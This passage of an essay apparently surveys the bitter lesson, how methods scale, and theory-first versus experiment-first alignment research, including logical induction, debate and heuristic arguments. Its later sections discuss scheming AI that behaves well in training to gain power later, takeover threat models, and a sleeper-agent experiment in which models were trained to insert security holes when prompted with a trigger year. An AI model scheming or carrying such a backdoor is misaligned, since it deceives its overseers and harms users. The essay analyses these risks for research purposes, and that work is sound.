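The fifth line of evidence, that different models seem to converge on similar representations, has already drawn published criticism. Gröger and colleagues reported in 2026 that this apparent convergence depends heavily on which measure of similarity is used, and Simon and his colleagues cite the result against their own case. Their program offers few bounds, but they do try to state the conditions under which it would be wrong. For example, one of their central assumptions is that real networks are rough approximations to infinitely large ones, and they say it would be refuted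 if being finite were shown to give networks some general benefit that they can't get in any other way.

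## The bitter lesson and its relation to proof

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards), argued that growth in computing power decides which methods win. He wrote that in 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computation had beaten methods built on human knowledge "by a large margin". His complaint differs from LeCun's, although people sometimes treat the essay and the return of neural networks as one story. LeCun blamed researchers for wanting proofs, whereas Sutton did not mention proofs and blamed researchers for building their own understanding of a problem into the machine.

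### Sutton's argument

The argument combines three claims, any of which could be false while the others held.

Sutton claims that the cost of computation keeps falling exponentially. Researchers tend to plan as if the computation available to them will stay the same, in which case adding knowledge of the problem is one of the few ways to do better. But he says that far more computation becomes available in slightly more time than a typical project takes.

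He also claims that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term and pleases the person who supplies it, but that the gains level off and the knowledge later holds the method back. He grants that knowledge and computation need not conflict, but thinks they do in practice, because a researcher has time for only one of them, people grow attached to their approach, and the added knowledge complicates a program in ways that make it harder to scale up.

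Finally, he claims that two methods, search and learning, can keep using more computation without any apparent limit. He therefore wants researchers to build in only the means of discovering things, not what people have already discovered.

Sutton's examples come from four fields. The chess machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 used massive, deep search. Most computer-chess researchers had been working on methods based on human understanding of the game, and they objected that brute force was not a general strategy and not how people play. Go followed the same course 20 years later, when programs combined search with a value function, an estimate of how good a position is, learned by playing against themselves. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, entrants who programmed in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract lost to entrants who used statistical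 methods and much more computation. In computer vision, researchers designed detectors for edges and other features, but neural networks with little built in beyond convolution later did much better.

The losers in these cases did not demand proofs. The linguists who wrote pronunciation rules and the chess programmers had no proof that their methods would work, and the hidden Markov models that won in speech had no training guarantee either. In the history of neural networks, Sutton's complaint fits the vision reviewers of 2011, who saw no need to learn features that people could design. It doesn't fit the researchers in the NIPS community who preferred SVMs, because an SVM with a standard kernel contains almost no human knowledge of the problem it is applied to.

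### Guarantees and scaling

A method can have either a guarantee or the ability to scale without having the other. Here, a method scales if more data and computation keep improving its results at an affordable price.

| | Does not scale well | Scales |
|---|---|---|
| Has a guarantee | SVM with a standard kernel | Tree search in a game with known rules |
| Has no guarantee | Hand-designed visual features | Deep network |

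SIFT, one of the hand-designed features that Sutton mentions, describes a patch of an image with 128 numbers. They record how strongly the brightness changes in eight directions in each of 16 cells. An engineer chose what these numbers measure, so training on a million more photographs would improve the classifier that uses them but would not change how SIFT describes a patch.

SVMs are slow to train on large datasets. The SVM's objective compares every training image with every other, so 60,000 images give a table of 3.6 billion similarities. The number of steps needed to solve the problem exactly grows with the cube of the number of images. Practical programs skip many of the comparisons, and their running time usually grows at a rate between the square and the cube. The kernel machine that Zhang and colleagues fitted to 60,000 digits, a close relative of the SVM, took about three minutes.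 At the same speed, and ignoring memory, the 1.28 million photographs of ImageNet would take between a day and three weeks, and a billion examples would take between 1,600 years and 26 million years.

For a neural network of a given size, the computation needed for one pass through the data grows in proportion to the number of examples. With a thousand times more computation, a neural network can therefore be trained on a thousand times more examples, while an SVM can be trained on only 10 to 32 times more.

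The SVM needs so much computation because of its table of comparisons, not because of its guarantee. Fixing a network's hidden units at random, as Rahimi and Recht did, removes the table and keeps training convex, so the computation grows in proportion to the data. But the hidden units then learn nothing from the extra examples. A method has to be practical to run at a large scale and also make good use of the data available there, and convexity doesn't determine whether it can do either.

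A tree search that follows every line of play to the end of the game provably finds a best move. Chess programs can't search that far, because a position has about 35 legal moves and looking eight moves ahead, counting both players, already gives more than two trillion lines. They stop early and estimate who is ahead, so the proof shows only that the chosen move is best according to those estimates. It doesn't imply that looking further ahead produces better chess, and around 1980 Dana Nau showed that in some artificial games deeper search makes the choices worse. People built faster machines and learned from them that deeper search does improve play in chess.

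The guarantees are still useful in their own right. Cook (2025), in *Rich Sutton's bitter lesson of AI*, points out that logic is often the better tool, even on big problems, when someone understands the problem and can write down the requirements. For example, an engineer can specify that a circuit must never enter a forbidden state, but nobody can write down the requirements for recognizing a giraffe.

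Deep networks had no guarantee that training would succeed and, before about 2010, little record of improving with scale. If someone had applied Sutton's advice in 1998 as "build in as little as possible", they would have chosen the SVM, because LeCun's convolutional network relied on years of design work specific to images. To choose correctly, they would have had to know which method would gain more from data and computers that did not yet exist.

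### Recognizing a scalable method in advance

One way to find out is to train each method at several small sizes and measure how fast it improves. For many networks, the part of the loss that training can remove falls roughly as a power of the computation C:

L(C) = a · C^(−α)

This is a straight line with steepness α on a graph with logarithmic axes. As an invented example, suppose an established method's loss follows 1.0 · C^(−0.10) and a new method's follows 1.5 · C^(−0.15). At C = 1 the new method's loss is 50 percent higher, and anyone who tested only at that size would reject it. The lines cross when C^0.05 = 1.5, at about 3,300 times the original computation, and beyond that the new method has the lower loss.

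In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test on language models. They compared the Transformer, which today's language models use, with the LSTM, the design it replaced after 2017. Their models had 1.6 million to 29 million weights. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to the amount of computation used in 2017 gives a factor of about 77. Most later refinements to the Transformer each reduced the computation needed by less than half, and their combined benefit was about the same at every model size tested.

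Small tests can even favor the wrong method. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) reports that LSTMs and convolutional networks can be more efficient than Transformers at small scales. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022), Tay, Dehghani and colleagues compared ten designs and found that the best one can change with size. The survey *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025) therefore advises choosing a design by how it scales rather than by its score at one size.

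This makes Sutton's advice somewhat useful in advance, but a small error in an exponent can greatly change the prediction. If the new method's true exponent in the invented example were 0.13 instead of 0.15, the lines would cross at 740,000 times the original computation instead of 3,300 times. In 2020 a group led by Jared Kaplan got the exponents wrong when measuring how to divide computation between a larger model and more text. Gundlach and colleagues recount that later work traced the error partly to the small models the group had used. Poor settings can also distort a slope, and a theory like μP helps by letting researchers compare small and large networks fairly.

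Even if the slope is correct, we don't know how much computation will be available. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within a week, in *A Better Lesson*, that Moore's law was slowing and that training costs, already beyond large university departments, were unsustainable. The computation behind notable models has nevertheless grown about 4.1-fold a year, according to an estimate used by Gundlach and colleagues. At that rate, a 3,300-fold increase takes less than six years, whereas it would take more than 17 if computing power doubled every 18 months. Cheaper chips therefore can't explain most of the growth, and Sutton's first claim understates how much his argument depends on companies being willing to pay.

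### Whether Sutton chose his cases after the fact

The essay lists contests in which a general method won. Nottingham, in *The Bitter Lesson six years on*, writes that the lesson "only becomes legible in hindsight". A fair test would take all the general methods that people in 1975 or 1995 expected to benefit from faster computers and count how many did. Sutton does not do this, and failures are easy to find. The General Problem Solver of the late 1950s was a pure search method that could handle only small puzzles, which is partly why researchers in the 1970s turned to expert knowledge. The SVM is a general learning method, but it was limited by the amount of computation needed to train it.

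Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of deep learning, objected to the selection for a different reason. In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020) he noted that games, object classification and speech recognition are closed-ended, while common sense is not. This point was stronger in 2020 than it is now, because language models have since become useful on a very wide range of tasks.

The winning systems also contained more human knowledge than the essay suggests. Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov, judged positions partly by rules its builders had worked out with grandmasters. Marcus argued in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that DeepMind's game-playing systems still had tree search or convolution built in, and would probably have done worse without them. Brooks made the same point about convolution in image labelling. He estimated that a network would need many orders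 of magnitude more computation if it had to learn that an object can appear anywhere in the frame.

Even chess has become a less clear example of the bitter lesson. Breunig (2025), in *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?*, cites Stockfish, the top chess program since 2020, as a counterexample. It is only a partial one, because Stockfish has since then combined a very fast search with a small neural network that evaluates positions, and search and learning are the two methods Sutton recommends. But Stockfish also relies on many chess-specific rules about which moves to skip, and with these rules it outperforms programs that learned everything from self-play.

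Sutton's defenders can answer that he was making a comparison. Convolution is one simple idea, and it replaced a large collection of hand-made detectors. Sutton himself now puts it more mildly, saying in Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that there is nothing wrong with prior knowledge, and that researchers do need fancy algorithms, provided the algorithms scale with computation. Gundlach and colleagues support him. Extrapolating from small models, they estimate that two changes account for 88 percent of the progress in training efficiency they could reconstruct up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. The changes are the switch to the Transformer and the corrected split of computation between model size and training text, and the benefit of both grows with scale.

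The milder version is more plausible but harder to apply. We count convolution as a scalable algorithm and SIFT as human knowledge largely because we know which of them won. Someone choosing in advance needs another way to tell them apart, and the best available is to measure how quickly each method improves with more compute. Sutton also doesn't say how long "the long run" is, so a hand-built method that is still ahead after ten years does not refute him. Since he concedes that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term, his advice is about which methods to pursue.

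### The human knowledge in training data

Language models are the hardest case to classify because they use more computation than almost anything before them but learn from text that people wrote. In *Richard Sutton* (September 2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told Sutton that people used his essay to justify scaling up language models. Sutton replied that it was "an interesting question" whether they are a case of the bitter lesson. He said that they scale with computation up to the limits of the internet, but are also a way of putting in a lot of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models another knowledge-based method that lost.

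On this account, the bitter lesson holds whether or not language models stay ahead. If they do, scaling will have worked, and if something else replaces them, they will be another example of a method built on human knowledge being overtaken. Sutton told Patel that the lesson was an observation about the past 70 years and need not apply to the next 70.

Anna Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, points out that Sutton's essay is about the knowledge of the researchers who build a system and leaves out the people who wrote its training data. Rogers thinks the analogy with chess and Go misled readers. A game program can generate as many games as it likes, choose which positions to study, and get equally reliable information from all of them. Text exists only if someone had a reason to write it, and its quality depends on that reason. Using text generated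 by another model doesn't remove the dependence on human writers, because that model learned from people too. She concludes that where human knowledge is a large part of what a system models, progress will always need better knowledge as well as better methods.

She also compares selecting training data to writing rules by hand. Developers now choose data mixtures that raise scores on particular benchmarks, so a team picks hundreds of examples of each pattern that an engineer would once have written as a rule. Brooks called this "sleight of hand" in 2019, because it moves the human work without removing it. The comparison is fair as a description of labor, but the two kinds of work scale differently. The same training procedure can teach a model French, tax law and computer code without anyone writing rules for them, whereas hand-written rules for one subject don't help with the next.

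Others defend training on human text because it saves computation, a reason Sutton should accept. Trask, in *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson*, argues that it would take an enormous amount of computation to rediscover what humans and evolution have already found. Patel suggested starting with a language model and then training it on experience. Sutton answered that starting with human knowledge had always been possible, and that in practice it "has always turned out to be bad", perhaps because people get locked into that approach. He cited AlphaZero, which improved on AlphaGo by learning without human games.

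The best evidence so far against Sutton's answer comes from mathematics. Patel pointed to a model that had learned from text, was then rewarded for correct solutions, and had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Rogers distrusts OpenAI's early scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, because the company had access to the benchmark's data. She notes that Google's Gemini 3 has since reportedly done better without such access, but she would not take any closed system's reported score at face value. The Olympiad result still suggests that starting from human text has not yet held these systems back in mathematics. Sutton replied to Patel that mathematics is different because a program can compute the consequences of a step, while it has to learn the consequences of an action in the world. Rogers could add that a machine can check a proof but not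 whether a summary of a court case is fair.

The same difficulty arises with simulated data. When an interviewer for Sequoia Capital objected that self-driving cars had learned effectively in simulators, Sutton's cofounder Khurram Javed replied that engineers had built those simulators and kept correcting them against real roads. Javed wants the program to build and correct its own simulator. If that worked, it would remove the human labor, but Sutton's proposed design, OaK, is still at an early stage. It needs networks that can keep learning without losing what they have already learned. *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (The Tech, 2026) reports that Sutton told an MIT audience the field does not yet have such networks, which is the main reason he can't show large-scale examples of OaK. Until someone can train such a system at several sizes,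 nobody can compare its slope with that of a language model.

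## Alignment research that starts from theory

Some alignment researchers accept Sutton's account of how AI progresses and find it alarming. Nate Soares wrote in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023) that the people leading the field have taken the bitter lesson to heart, and that the fastest route to more powerful systems probably won't reveal much about how they work. He thinks the prospects for aligning an AI smarter than people are dim without a science of artificial minds. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that was long the main center of mathematical research on alignment.

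### Why understanding should come first

In 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a cofounder of MIRI, explained its research with a dialogue set in a world that has airplanes but not calculus or Newton's laws. An engineer wants to point a rocket at the Moon and steer on the way, as pilots do. A mathematician answers that nobody can sketch the path of even a simplified rocket, so the chance of reaching the Moon is about zero. She is trying to work out how fast an ideal cannon must fire a ball for it to circle a perfectly round, airless Earth forever. She knows nobody will launch a rocket from a cannon, but it worries her that she can't solve this problem, because anyone who could plan a Moon landing would find it easy. She claims only that a theorem would raise the chance of a landing above zero.

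The dialogue gives a reason to study idealized problems but not to solve them before building anything, since builders whose rocket misses the Moon can try again. Soares's essay gives a chain of claims for solving them first, each of which people can dispute separately.

He expects any AI powerful enough to endanger the world to behave as if it cared about outcomes, because developers want systems that can steer events toward distant goals, such as a cure for cancer. But he doesn't expect it to care about the outcomes they intended. Natural selection favored humans who passed on their genes, but it produced people who like ice cream, and only when it is frozen. He thinks training will similarly leave an AI with odd preferences that were only correlated with good scores.

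He also claims that good behavior in a weaker system is poor evidence about a stronger one. Suppose a country tests whether Bob would be a safe dictator by making him mock dictator of his town, and he behaves well. The townspeople could still beat him up or take away the job, whereas a real dictator can send the army to intimidate parliament. An AI in a laboratory can't seize power either, so its good behavior there shows little about what it would do if it could. In another post, Soares calls the point at which a system becomes generally capable the "sharp left turn", and he expects it to break many of the properties that had kept the system aligned.

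Finally, the first serious failure may be irreversible. Engineers usually learn from failures, but if an AI takes control, nobody may be able to repair it. Soares concludes that people will have to rely on a theory of how AI systems think for some parts of the design, because only a theory can connect what they see in the laboratory with a situation they can't test beforehand.

The same reasoning counts against the theory, as Soares admits. Newton's mechanics predicted almost everything anyone had measured, but its predictions would be wrong for a spacecraft traveling near the speed of light, and the only warnings were small anomalies such as the drift in Mercury's orbit. A theory of AI minds could likewise fit every laboratory result and be wrong in the one case that matters. But a theory gives a stated reason why a system should stay safe, which researchers can check on weaker systems.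 Soares proposes two such checks as tests of real understanding. He wants researchers to write by hand small programs that do what a trained network does, and to predict the network's strange failures before anyone observes them. Both tests require experiments on existing networks, so even on his account theory can't come entirely first.

One reader replied that the Wright brothers solved the problem of steering only after they had built gliders that flew well enough for steering to matter. Similarly, the Apollo program landed people on the Moon at the first attempt, after years of flights that tested the parts separately. Soares could accept both examples, because a glider crash kills at most the pilot and a lunar lander does not make plans. The dispute is mostly about whether dangerous abilities will arrive gradually enough for people to learn from each system how to handle the next.

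By 2023 Soares no longer recommended simply doing more theory. He thinks anyone who figures out how an AI works will learn to make it more capable before learning to aim it, and that regulators won't be able to tell real solutions from false ones. He therefore recommends that developers stop.

### Logical induction

MIRI's best-known theorem concerns a gap in probability theory, which requires that if A implies B, B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then every true statement, including 1 + 1 = 2, implies that it is a 7, so a perfect reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of the sum, even before calculating it. Probability theory therefore can't describe someone who is unsure of a fact only because they haven't had time to work it out. An AI that reasons about its own program, or about a more capable successor, would often be in that position. MIRI's 2015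 essay *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory* compares a theory of this kind of uncertainty to calculus in the rocket story.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats beliefs as prices. Each day, the reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for a share in each mathematical statement. A share pays $1 if its statement is true. A "deductive process" slowly publishes proved theorems. Traders buy and sell at the reasoner's prices, each following a strategy computable in polynomial time, meaning that the computing time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A trader's possible gains and losses are calculated by valuing its shares in every way consistent with the theorems published so far. The trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. The reasoner is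 a logical inductor if no trader with a polynomial-time strategy can exploit it.

One consequence is that the prices of a logical inductor must settle down. Suppose the price of φ kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents forever. A trader could exploit the market by buying one share each time the price fell below 40 cents and selling it when the price rose above 60. It would gain at least 20 cents a round, or at least $200 after 1,000 rounds, and never risk more than 40 cents. The trader has to limit its holdings because its possible losses must be limited. If it bought 10 shares, then 100, then 1,000, it might profit every time, but its possible losses would have no limit, so it would not count as exploiting the market.

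Similar arguments show that the reasoner will come to price "the nth digit of π is a 7" at about 10 cents for large n, if no quick method predicts the digits. It also learns accurate beliefs about its current beliefs, without paradoxes of self-reference, and trusts its future beliefs more than its present ones. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) stressed in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that a single criterion implies all these properties.

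They also proved that a computer program can meet the criterion. The program lists every polynomial-time trader, gives each a budget, and combines them into one firm in which later traders have ever smaller weights. Each day it computes the firm's trades and sets prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing. If any single trader could exploit the market, the firm could too, so these prices keep every trader from exploiting it.

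These guarantees take effect only eventually, and nobody can compute when. If someone had a formula for how long to wait until the price of any provable statement passes 99 cents, and similar formulas for prices closer to $1, they could find out whether a statement is provable by waiting and checking its price. Logicians have proved that no program can do this for every statement. Vapnik's formula gave the post office a numerical guarantee, though a useless one, while logical induction gives none for any particular day. Garrabrant and his colleagues called their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The algorithm wastes resources, makes no decisions, and has no part that corresponds to a neural network. The paper defines precisely what good reasoning under limited time could mean, but it offers no way to train or check an AI.

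### MIRI's judgment of its own research

Logical induction belongs to agent foundations, a program that MIRI made its main focus in 2013. In 2017 MIRI shifted most of its effort to new, engineering-heavy and largely unpublished work. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) quotes Soares on the part he had found most exciting, the search for workable foundations for alignable AI that did not depend on gradient descent. He said it had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to keep it as their main effort. He was judging the 2017 program, but his judgment also affected the reputation of agent foundations. A reader commenting on John Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) wrote that MIRI's declared defeat convinced many people that any approach of this kind was doomed. Outsiders can't check whether that conclusion is fair because they have not seen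 most of the failed work.

By 2024, MIRI was pessimistic about the whole field, writing that alignment research had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster" (MIRI, 2024). In MIRI's 2024 strategy update, its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, explained that the organization was changing strategy because it had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and because politicians and the public had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than it expected. In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI named communication and policy change as its new top priority, with the aim of an international agreement to halt frontier development for a very long time. The agent foundations team left at the end of June 2024 (MIRI, 2024). A new network applied for funding on behalf of several former members but received only relatively small amounts.

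MIRI has not been short of money since. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reported $3.4 million from the fundraiser, $2.9 million from an anonymous donor and $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, which together roughly tripled MIRI's reserves. In late 2025, MIRI had a communications team and a governance team and supported only "a small amount" of in-house technical alignment research, according to MIRI (2025).

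Not everyone at MIRI agreed with the turn away from research. Lisa Thiergart dissented in the 2024 strategy update, arguing that research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term and that regulators and laboratories lacked technical arguments most of all, ideally ones based on experiments. Another employee, commenting in a personal capacity on MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, called agent foundations "a slam dunk at the time" because many of its ideas have become basic to how people discuss agency in AI.

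MIRI gave up on agent foundations largely because it expected to run out of time. In a fall 2023 poll of most of its researchers, the median guess was that human-level AI was nine years away. Someone who expects 40 years could share MIRI's view of the problem and still choose agent foundations. Soares and Yudkowsky go further, and think people should first find ways to make themselves more intelligent and leave alignment to their improved successors. But a reader of the strategy update estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches, many of them with similar assumptions, so their failure is weak evidence that the problem is beyond human ability.

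### Theory aimed at trained networks

Newer theoretical programs start from systems that someone might train. Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies what it calls heuristic arguments. A proof that a network never gives a certain dangerous answer would have to cover every input, and nobody knows how to write one for a large network. ARC instead looks for estimates of a network's behavior that researchers could calculate from its weights and revise as they learn more.

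In 2022 Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu proposed a default rule for such estimates, the presumption of independence, which multiplies the probabilities of two events unless there is a reason to think they are related. If a dangerous output requires two hidden units to be active together, and each is active on one input in 30,000, the first estimate is one in 900 million, which is too rare to find by testing a million inputs. If someone then notices that both units respond to the same word, the estimate goes up. Mathematicians reason like this about prime numbers when they have no proof.

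Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of ARC tried related methods on small language models in 2024. They chose outputs that occur on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion random inputs, and tested how well several methods estimated those frequencies. Extrapolating from the network's internal activity, the method closest to ARC's theory, did better than plain sampling. Importance sampling, which looks for inputs likely to trigger the output and then corrects for how they were chosen, did better still. In late 2025 Neyman described the goal as an algorithm that reads a network's weights and estimates its average output at least as well as running it on random inputs, with the same amount of computation. In early 2026 ARC published a set of networks with fewer than 1,500 weights as a challenge to anyone who wants to explain one completely.

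Leopold Aschenbrenner, in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023), described this work as "trying to solve alignment via galaxy-brained math proofs". He expected alignment to come from experiments and hacks, as nearly all progress in deep learning had. His description is slightly inaccurate, since ARC's program gives up on proofs from the start. But his doubt about scale is fair, because the challenge networks are about one-fiftieth the size of the post office's digit reader.

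Other researchers still want proofs. In 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed an approach called guaranteed safe AI. It combines a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier, which checks a proof that the AI meets the specification within the world model. For an insulin pump, the world model would be equations for how meals and insulin change a patient's blood sugar. The specification would require blood sugar to stay in a safe range with very high probability, and the verifier would check a proof that it does for every meal the equations allow. If the patient catches flu and the equations no longer hold, the proof is still correct but no longer shows that the pump is safe.

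The 2024 paper is a proposal, and the nearest working examples are small. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved facts about 45 networks, each with 300 hidden units, that advise pilots how to avoid collisions, including that a network always recommends a hard right turn if another aircraft is near and coming from the left. In 2024 Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 tiny transformers to pick the largest of a few numbers and tried 102 ways of proving a minimum accuracy. Short proofs gave weak guarantees unless they rested on a correct account of how the network worked. ARIA, a British government funding agency, has committed £59 million to a program that Dalrymple designed. The program's first funding call, in 2024, was for mathematical languages in which to write world models and specifications. Writing the specification may be the harder part, because nobody can define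 a misleading answer as precisely as engineers can define a collision.

Theoretical work on debate tries to replace a complete specification with a human judge. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question while a person who knows less than either decides who won. For example, directly checking a claim that a chess position is winning by looking eight moves ahead means examining more than two trillion lines of play. In a debate, one side names its best move, the other names its best reply, and so on. The judge examines only the resulting line of eight moves, because a player who had a better move would have named it. In complexity theory, a judge with limited time who reads one written argument can settle the problems in a class called NP. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle every problem in PSPACE,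 the class of problems a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time.

The theorem assumes perfect debaters, and later work has mostly aimed to weaken that assumption. An honest debater may not have enough computing power to win. In 2023 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed debates in which honesty wins with a modest amount of computation, even against a liar who uses exponentially more. A liar can also break a false claim into a hundred plausible steps, knowing that one is wrong but not which one, and the honest debater can't identify the error. A 2025 paper by the same three researchers handles such cases if the answer isn't too sensitive to small changes in the judged probability of each step.

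The original 2018 paper included an experiment with handwritten digits. A judge that saw only six pixels of each image identified 59.4 percent of the digits, and 88.9 percent when two debaters chose the pixels, one arguing for the right digit and one for a wrong one. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about stories the judges could not read. Human judges answered 88 percent correctly, compared with 60 percent without a debate. These results suggest that debate helps with the tasks tried so far, but they do not show that training will find the honest strategy the theorems describe. A 2025 sketch of a safety case, from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, treats that as a separate claim, which developers would have to support with evidence from training.

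### Two uses of the streetlight

Critics of agent foundations most often complain that its theorems have no clear connection to neural networks. They also say its researchers assumed the wrong kind of AI, with unlimited computing power or a sharp boundary between the program and its surroundings, whereas networks run on finite hardware and researchers can inspect and modify them. The point about computing power is unfair to logical induction, which is about reasoners with limited time, although its algorithm would take impractically long to run. MIRI's later work on "embedded agency" was an attempt to drop the sharp boundary. The lack of feedback is harder to answer. Mathematicians can check a proof, but a correct proof doesn't show that they defined the right thing, and without a system to test they could work from a wrong definition for years.

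Defenders reply that theorists identified problems, such as systems that pursue a measured proxy instead of the real goal, before experimenters studied them in trained networks. Skeptics answer that this conceptual work needed little mathematics, which seems right for most of the examples. The defenders' stronger argument is about how to divide the field's effort. Nobody knows how much time is left, and methods that work on AI at roughly human level may fail on much more capable systems. Someone good at proofs may be no use at running experiments, and theorems about idealized agents are unlikely to speed up AI development. These points support pursuing such work, in Laudan's sense, with some of the field's people and money, but they don't justify relying on its results yet.

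LeCun accused people who wanted theorems of looking for their keys under the streetlight, and Wentworth makes the same charge against most alignment research. He imagines two newcomers. Alice works on how to make a model report what it knows even if someone has tampered with its sensors. She correctly sees that she has made no progress and moves to another field. Bob works on debate, produces some small results, and gets more funding. Wentworth thinks that as this repeats across the field, most people end up working on easy problems, whether or not those problems matter. He also thinks that companies adopt whichever theory of safety lets them keep racing, and that newcomers who notice the hard part flinch and then find a reason to work on something else. He blames recruitment from student clubs and wants people with roughly the skills of a physics postdoc, in a community mostly separate from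 the present one.

The account of funding is plausible, but Wentworth says he takes it as given that most researchers are on the wrong problems, and refers readers elsewhere for the arguments. If anyone who disagrees is rationalizing, no reply could count against his view. A later reviewer thought much of what he calls streetlighting is a sensible choice of solvable problems, and said he was wrong about the technical background of people in a leading training program. His account of selection also applies to theorists, because a proved theorem is a tangible result too, and people may prove what they can about a convenient problem. "Logical Induction" solved a well-defined problem elegantly, but describes its result as impractical.

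### Counting arguments

One way to start from theory is to predict what training will produce by counting the possible outcomes. Joe Carlsmith examined this argument at length in a 2023 report on scheming, his term for an AI that behaves well in training in order to gain power later. A model might score well because it wants what its trainers want, or because it wants almost anything else in the long term, such as more paperclips, and behaves well to avoid being changed. Many more goals lead to good scores in the second way, so training seems likely to find one of them. Carlsmith put the chance of scheming at about 25 percent for advanced AI trained with fairly ordinary methods. He relied on a cautious version of the argument, that so many possible goals lead to scheming that nobody should dismiss the possibility without a reason to think training avoids them.

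In 2024 Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected that the counting argument for scheming would also imply that neural networks can't generalize. In the post office's case, there are 10^10,000 ways to label the 10,000 test images, and a large network could produce nearly any of them while labeling the training images perfectly. Only about 10^615 of those labelings are at least 98 percent correct. If training were equally likely to produce any of them, success would be practically impossible, but the plain networks of 2003 got 98.4 percent. Counting misleads here, as did bounds based on the size of a class of networks, because training strongly favors some members of the class. Belrose and Pope concluded that counting provides no evidence for scheming. They also doubt that networks contain a separate goal that training could set to any of a thousand things.

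Evan Hubinger, who had made a similar argument for scheming, replied that they should have counted the settings of the weights, or the programs, that produce each behavior. Memorizing thousands of arbitrary labels takes a long program, so few settings do it, while a schemer could be fairly simple, with one goal and the general ability to work out that good behavior serves it. Carlsmith's caution is also still justified in one respect. Training images and test images come from the same source, so a network that had memorized its training labels would do badly on the test. A schemer would do as well on held-out cases as an honest model, so success on them is no evidence about which of the two training has produced.

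Belrose and Pope are right that a count is not evidence about scheming without an account of what training favors. Hubinger accepts this, since his reply relies on a claim about simplicity. But nobody can yet measure how simple a goal is for a network, and the theories of training described earlier predict quantities such as the loss, not motives. Neither side can currently derive a probability of scheming from theory.

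## Alignment research that starts from experiments

Researchers can put a model in a situation where it would benefit from deceiving its users and measure how often it deceives them, without first settling the counting argument. People who work this way argue that fields rarely get far without new evidence, and that future AI systems will probably resemble today's closely enough for tests on present models to be informative.

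### The case for experiments

A long argument can go wrong at any step without anyone noticing until an observation contradicts the result. If each step independently has a 90 percent chance of being right, a ten-step argument has about a 35 percent chance. History gives this worry some support. For centuries, physicians split into rival schools that refined their arguments against each other and settled very little. Evolution by natural selection follows from facts that every farmer knew, such as that offspring resemble their parents and some animals leave more offspring than others, yet nobody worked it out in full before Darwin and Wallace. General relativity is the usual example of a theory that ran ahead of experiment, but there are few others.

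This shows that alignment researchers need evidence, but not that present systems can supply the kind they need. Paul Christiano gave a reason to think they can in a 2016 essay. He used the term "prosaic AGI" for a generally intelligent system built with known techniques, without discovering anything fundamental about intelligence. If AGI will be prosaic, researchers can already study alignment on networks trained by gradient descent, without waiting to find out what powerful AI looks like. He was also answering people, especially at MIRI, who thought that aligning such a system was probably hopeless. His forecast has held up well so far, since developers built the much more capable systems of 2026 largely by scaling up neural networks.

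In the same year, Christiano, Dario Amodei (who now heads the AI company Anthropic) and four colleagues published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a list of problems that researchers could start on right away. Their running example is a cleaning robot. It might knock over a vase because its reward depends only on clearing up dirt. If the reward is for seeing no mess, it might cover the mess instead of cleaning it. Its owner can't inspect every job, so it has to learn from occasional feedback. While trying things out, it might put a wet mop in an electrical outlet, and habits it learned in a factory might be dangerous in an office. Researchers can reproduce each of these accidents in a small simulation and compare remedies, but they can't do that with a superhuman AI taking over a country.

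Researchers can also deliberately create dangerous behavior in models that are still too weak to do harm. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and his colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior, which was most persistent in the largest models. Training a model against prompts that elicited the bad behavior could even teach it to recognize the trigger more precisely and behave well whenever the trigger was absent. Because the researchers trained the behavior in deliberately, the experiment is not evidence that ordinary training would produce it. But it showed that standard safety training can fail to remove such behavior if it does arise, which would have been hard to establish by argument alone.

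### Learning from human preferences

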